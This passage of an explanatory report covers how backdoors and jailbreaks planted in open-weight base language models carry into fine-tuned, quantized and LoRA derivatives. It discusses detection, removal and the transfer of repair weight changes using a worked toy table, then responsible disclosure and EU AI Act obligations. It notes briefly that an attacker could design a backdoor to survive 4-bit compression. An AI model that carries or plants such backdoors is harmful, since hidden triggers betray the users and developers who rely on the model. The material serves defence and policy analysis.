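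A filter that rejects inputs containing a known trigger takes less compute than retraining but may miss other triggers. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in backdoored models. Zhao and colleagues argue that retraining avoids this problem in their case because all the triggers lead to the same few representations, and correcting some of the triggers disables the others.

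Repair is sometimes possible without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a form of adversarial training applied to a model's internal activations improved the removal of unknown backdoors. Undoing the changes that a detector picks up may not remove a backdoor, because the weights that reveal its trigger aren't necessarily the ones that make it work. After Khilar reset all the scanned weights to their values in the base model, the backdoor still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

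Compression can also disable a backdoor by accident. In Tanveer's tests, three directly edited models produced the planted output at full precision, but none did after rounding to 4 bits. An attacker who expected users to compress the model could allow for this when planting the backdoor.

### Can the same weight change repair every derivative?

Repeating the fine-tuning costs money, and the maker may no longer have the data. Suppose instead that the base's developer publishes the repair as a weight change δ, so that W₀ + δ is the repaired base. Each maker could then add it to an existing derivative:

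W₀ + ΔW + δ

Applying the base model's repair to a derivative is easy if the derivative is a separate LoRA adapter, because the maker only has to replace the stored base and keep the adapter. For a quantized model, the maker would add the repair's weight change, δ, to the full-precision weights and round again. The maker can't add δ if the derivative and its parent have matrices of different shapes, as the smaller Ministral 3 models and their parent do.

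Some evidence suggests that weight changes can transfer between models. Zhong and Raghunathan cite work by Cao and others (2025), who took the difference in weights between a raw model and its instruction-tuned version and added it to another raw model with the same architecture. The second model picked up the instruction-following behaviour. A security repair is harder than transferring a broad skill like this, because it has to remove one specific response and keep whatever the derivative's maker added.

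In the two-weight model used earlier to explain backdoor survival, the score is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂, and the attacker's weights of (0, 1) give the trigger a score of 1 instead of the correct −1. The developer repairs the base by subtracting 2 from w₂. The table shows what can go wrong when three makers apply the same change to their fine-tunes.

| Model | Weights before | Trigger score before | Weights after | Trigger score after | Score on own task after (correct score) |
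|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, −1) | −1 | not applicable |
| Mathematics, answers in words | (−1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 (−1) |
| Code, answers in words | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, −2) | −2 | −3 (−1) |
| Code, answers with commands | (1, 2) | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 (3) |

The repair works perfectly on the mathematics model, which never used w₂. It overshoots on the first code model, which had already lost most of the backdoor. In the second code model, fine-tuning had strengthened the backdoor, so the repair only weakens it and also damages the model's ability to issue the commands it should.

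In real models, the changes may overlap less than this. *modelDNA* notes that weight changes from different fine-tuning runs are usually almost at right angles, which suggests that adding a repair to a derivative would often cause little interference. But this is an average over a very large number of weights, and a repair can still conflict with a derivative's changes in the few weights that matter most. A published δ would be a good starting point for a derivative's maker, who should then test whether the flaw is fixed and whether the model still does its own task well, and fine-tune briefly if necessary.

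A corrected tokenizer file can be copied to any derivative that uses the same tokenizer, but a list of replacements for glitch tokens, such as GlitchPatch's, has to be rebuilt for each derivative.

### Who should hear about a flaw, and who has to fix it?

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and others, argues that reporting of AI flaws lags far behind reporting of software flaws. It proposes a standard format for flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. It argues for the shared system on the grounds that jailbreaks often work on several companies' systems.

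A flaw in an open base is harder to report than one in a few large services. Tang and colleagues could inform nine companies about their glitch-token attack, but a popular base may have thousands of derivatives, and the makers of the private ones may be unknown. Publishing a working prompt would warn those makers but also help attackers. One compromise is to announce which base is affected and give the prompt only to makers who ask and can show that they run a derivative. This would be slower than an open announcement, and some makers would never see the notice.

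In the European Union, the AI Act puts most duties concerning general-purpose models on the provider, usually the company that developed the base. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies the model becomes a provider too only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation spent on training the original. For models of the same size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need around 12 trillion to exceed the threshold, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. A modifier who does exceed it has duties only for the modification.

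The Act also exempts developers who release models under free and open-source licences from some provider duties, including giving technical documentation to companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which by default include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Most of the transfer experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion weights, which fall far below that threshold.

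For a small open base, these rules therefore don't clearly oblige anyone to repair an inherited jailbreak or backdoor in a derivative. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, come closer to doing so, but they don't apply yet. They make the provider of the finished system responsible for its resistance to poisoned models and adversarial inputs, whoever trained the base.
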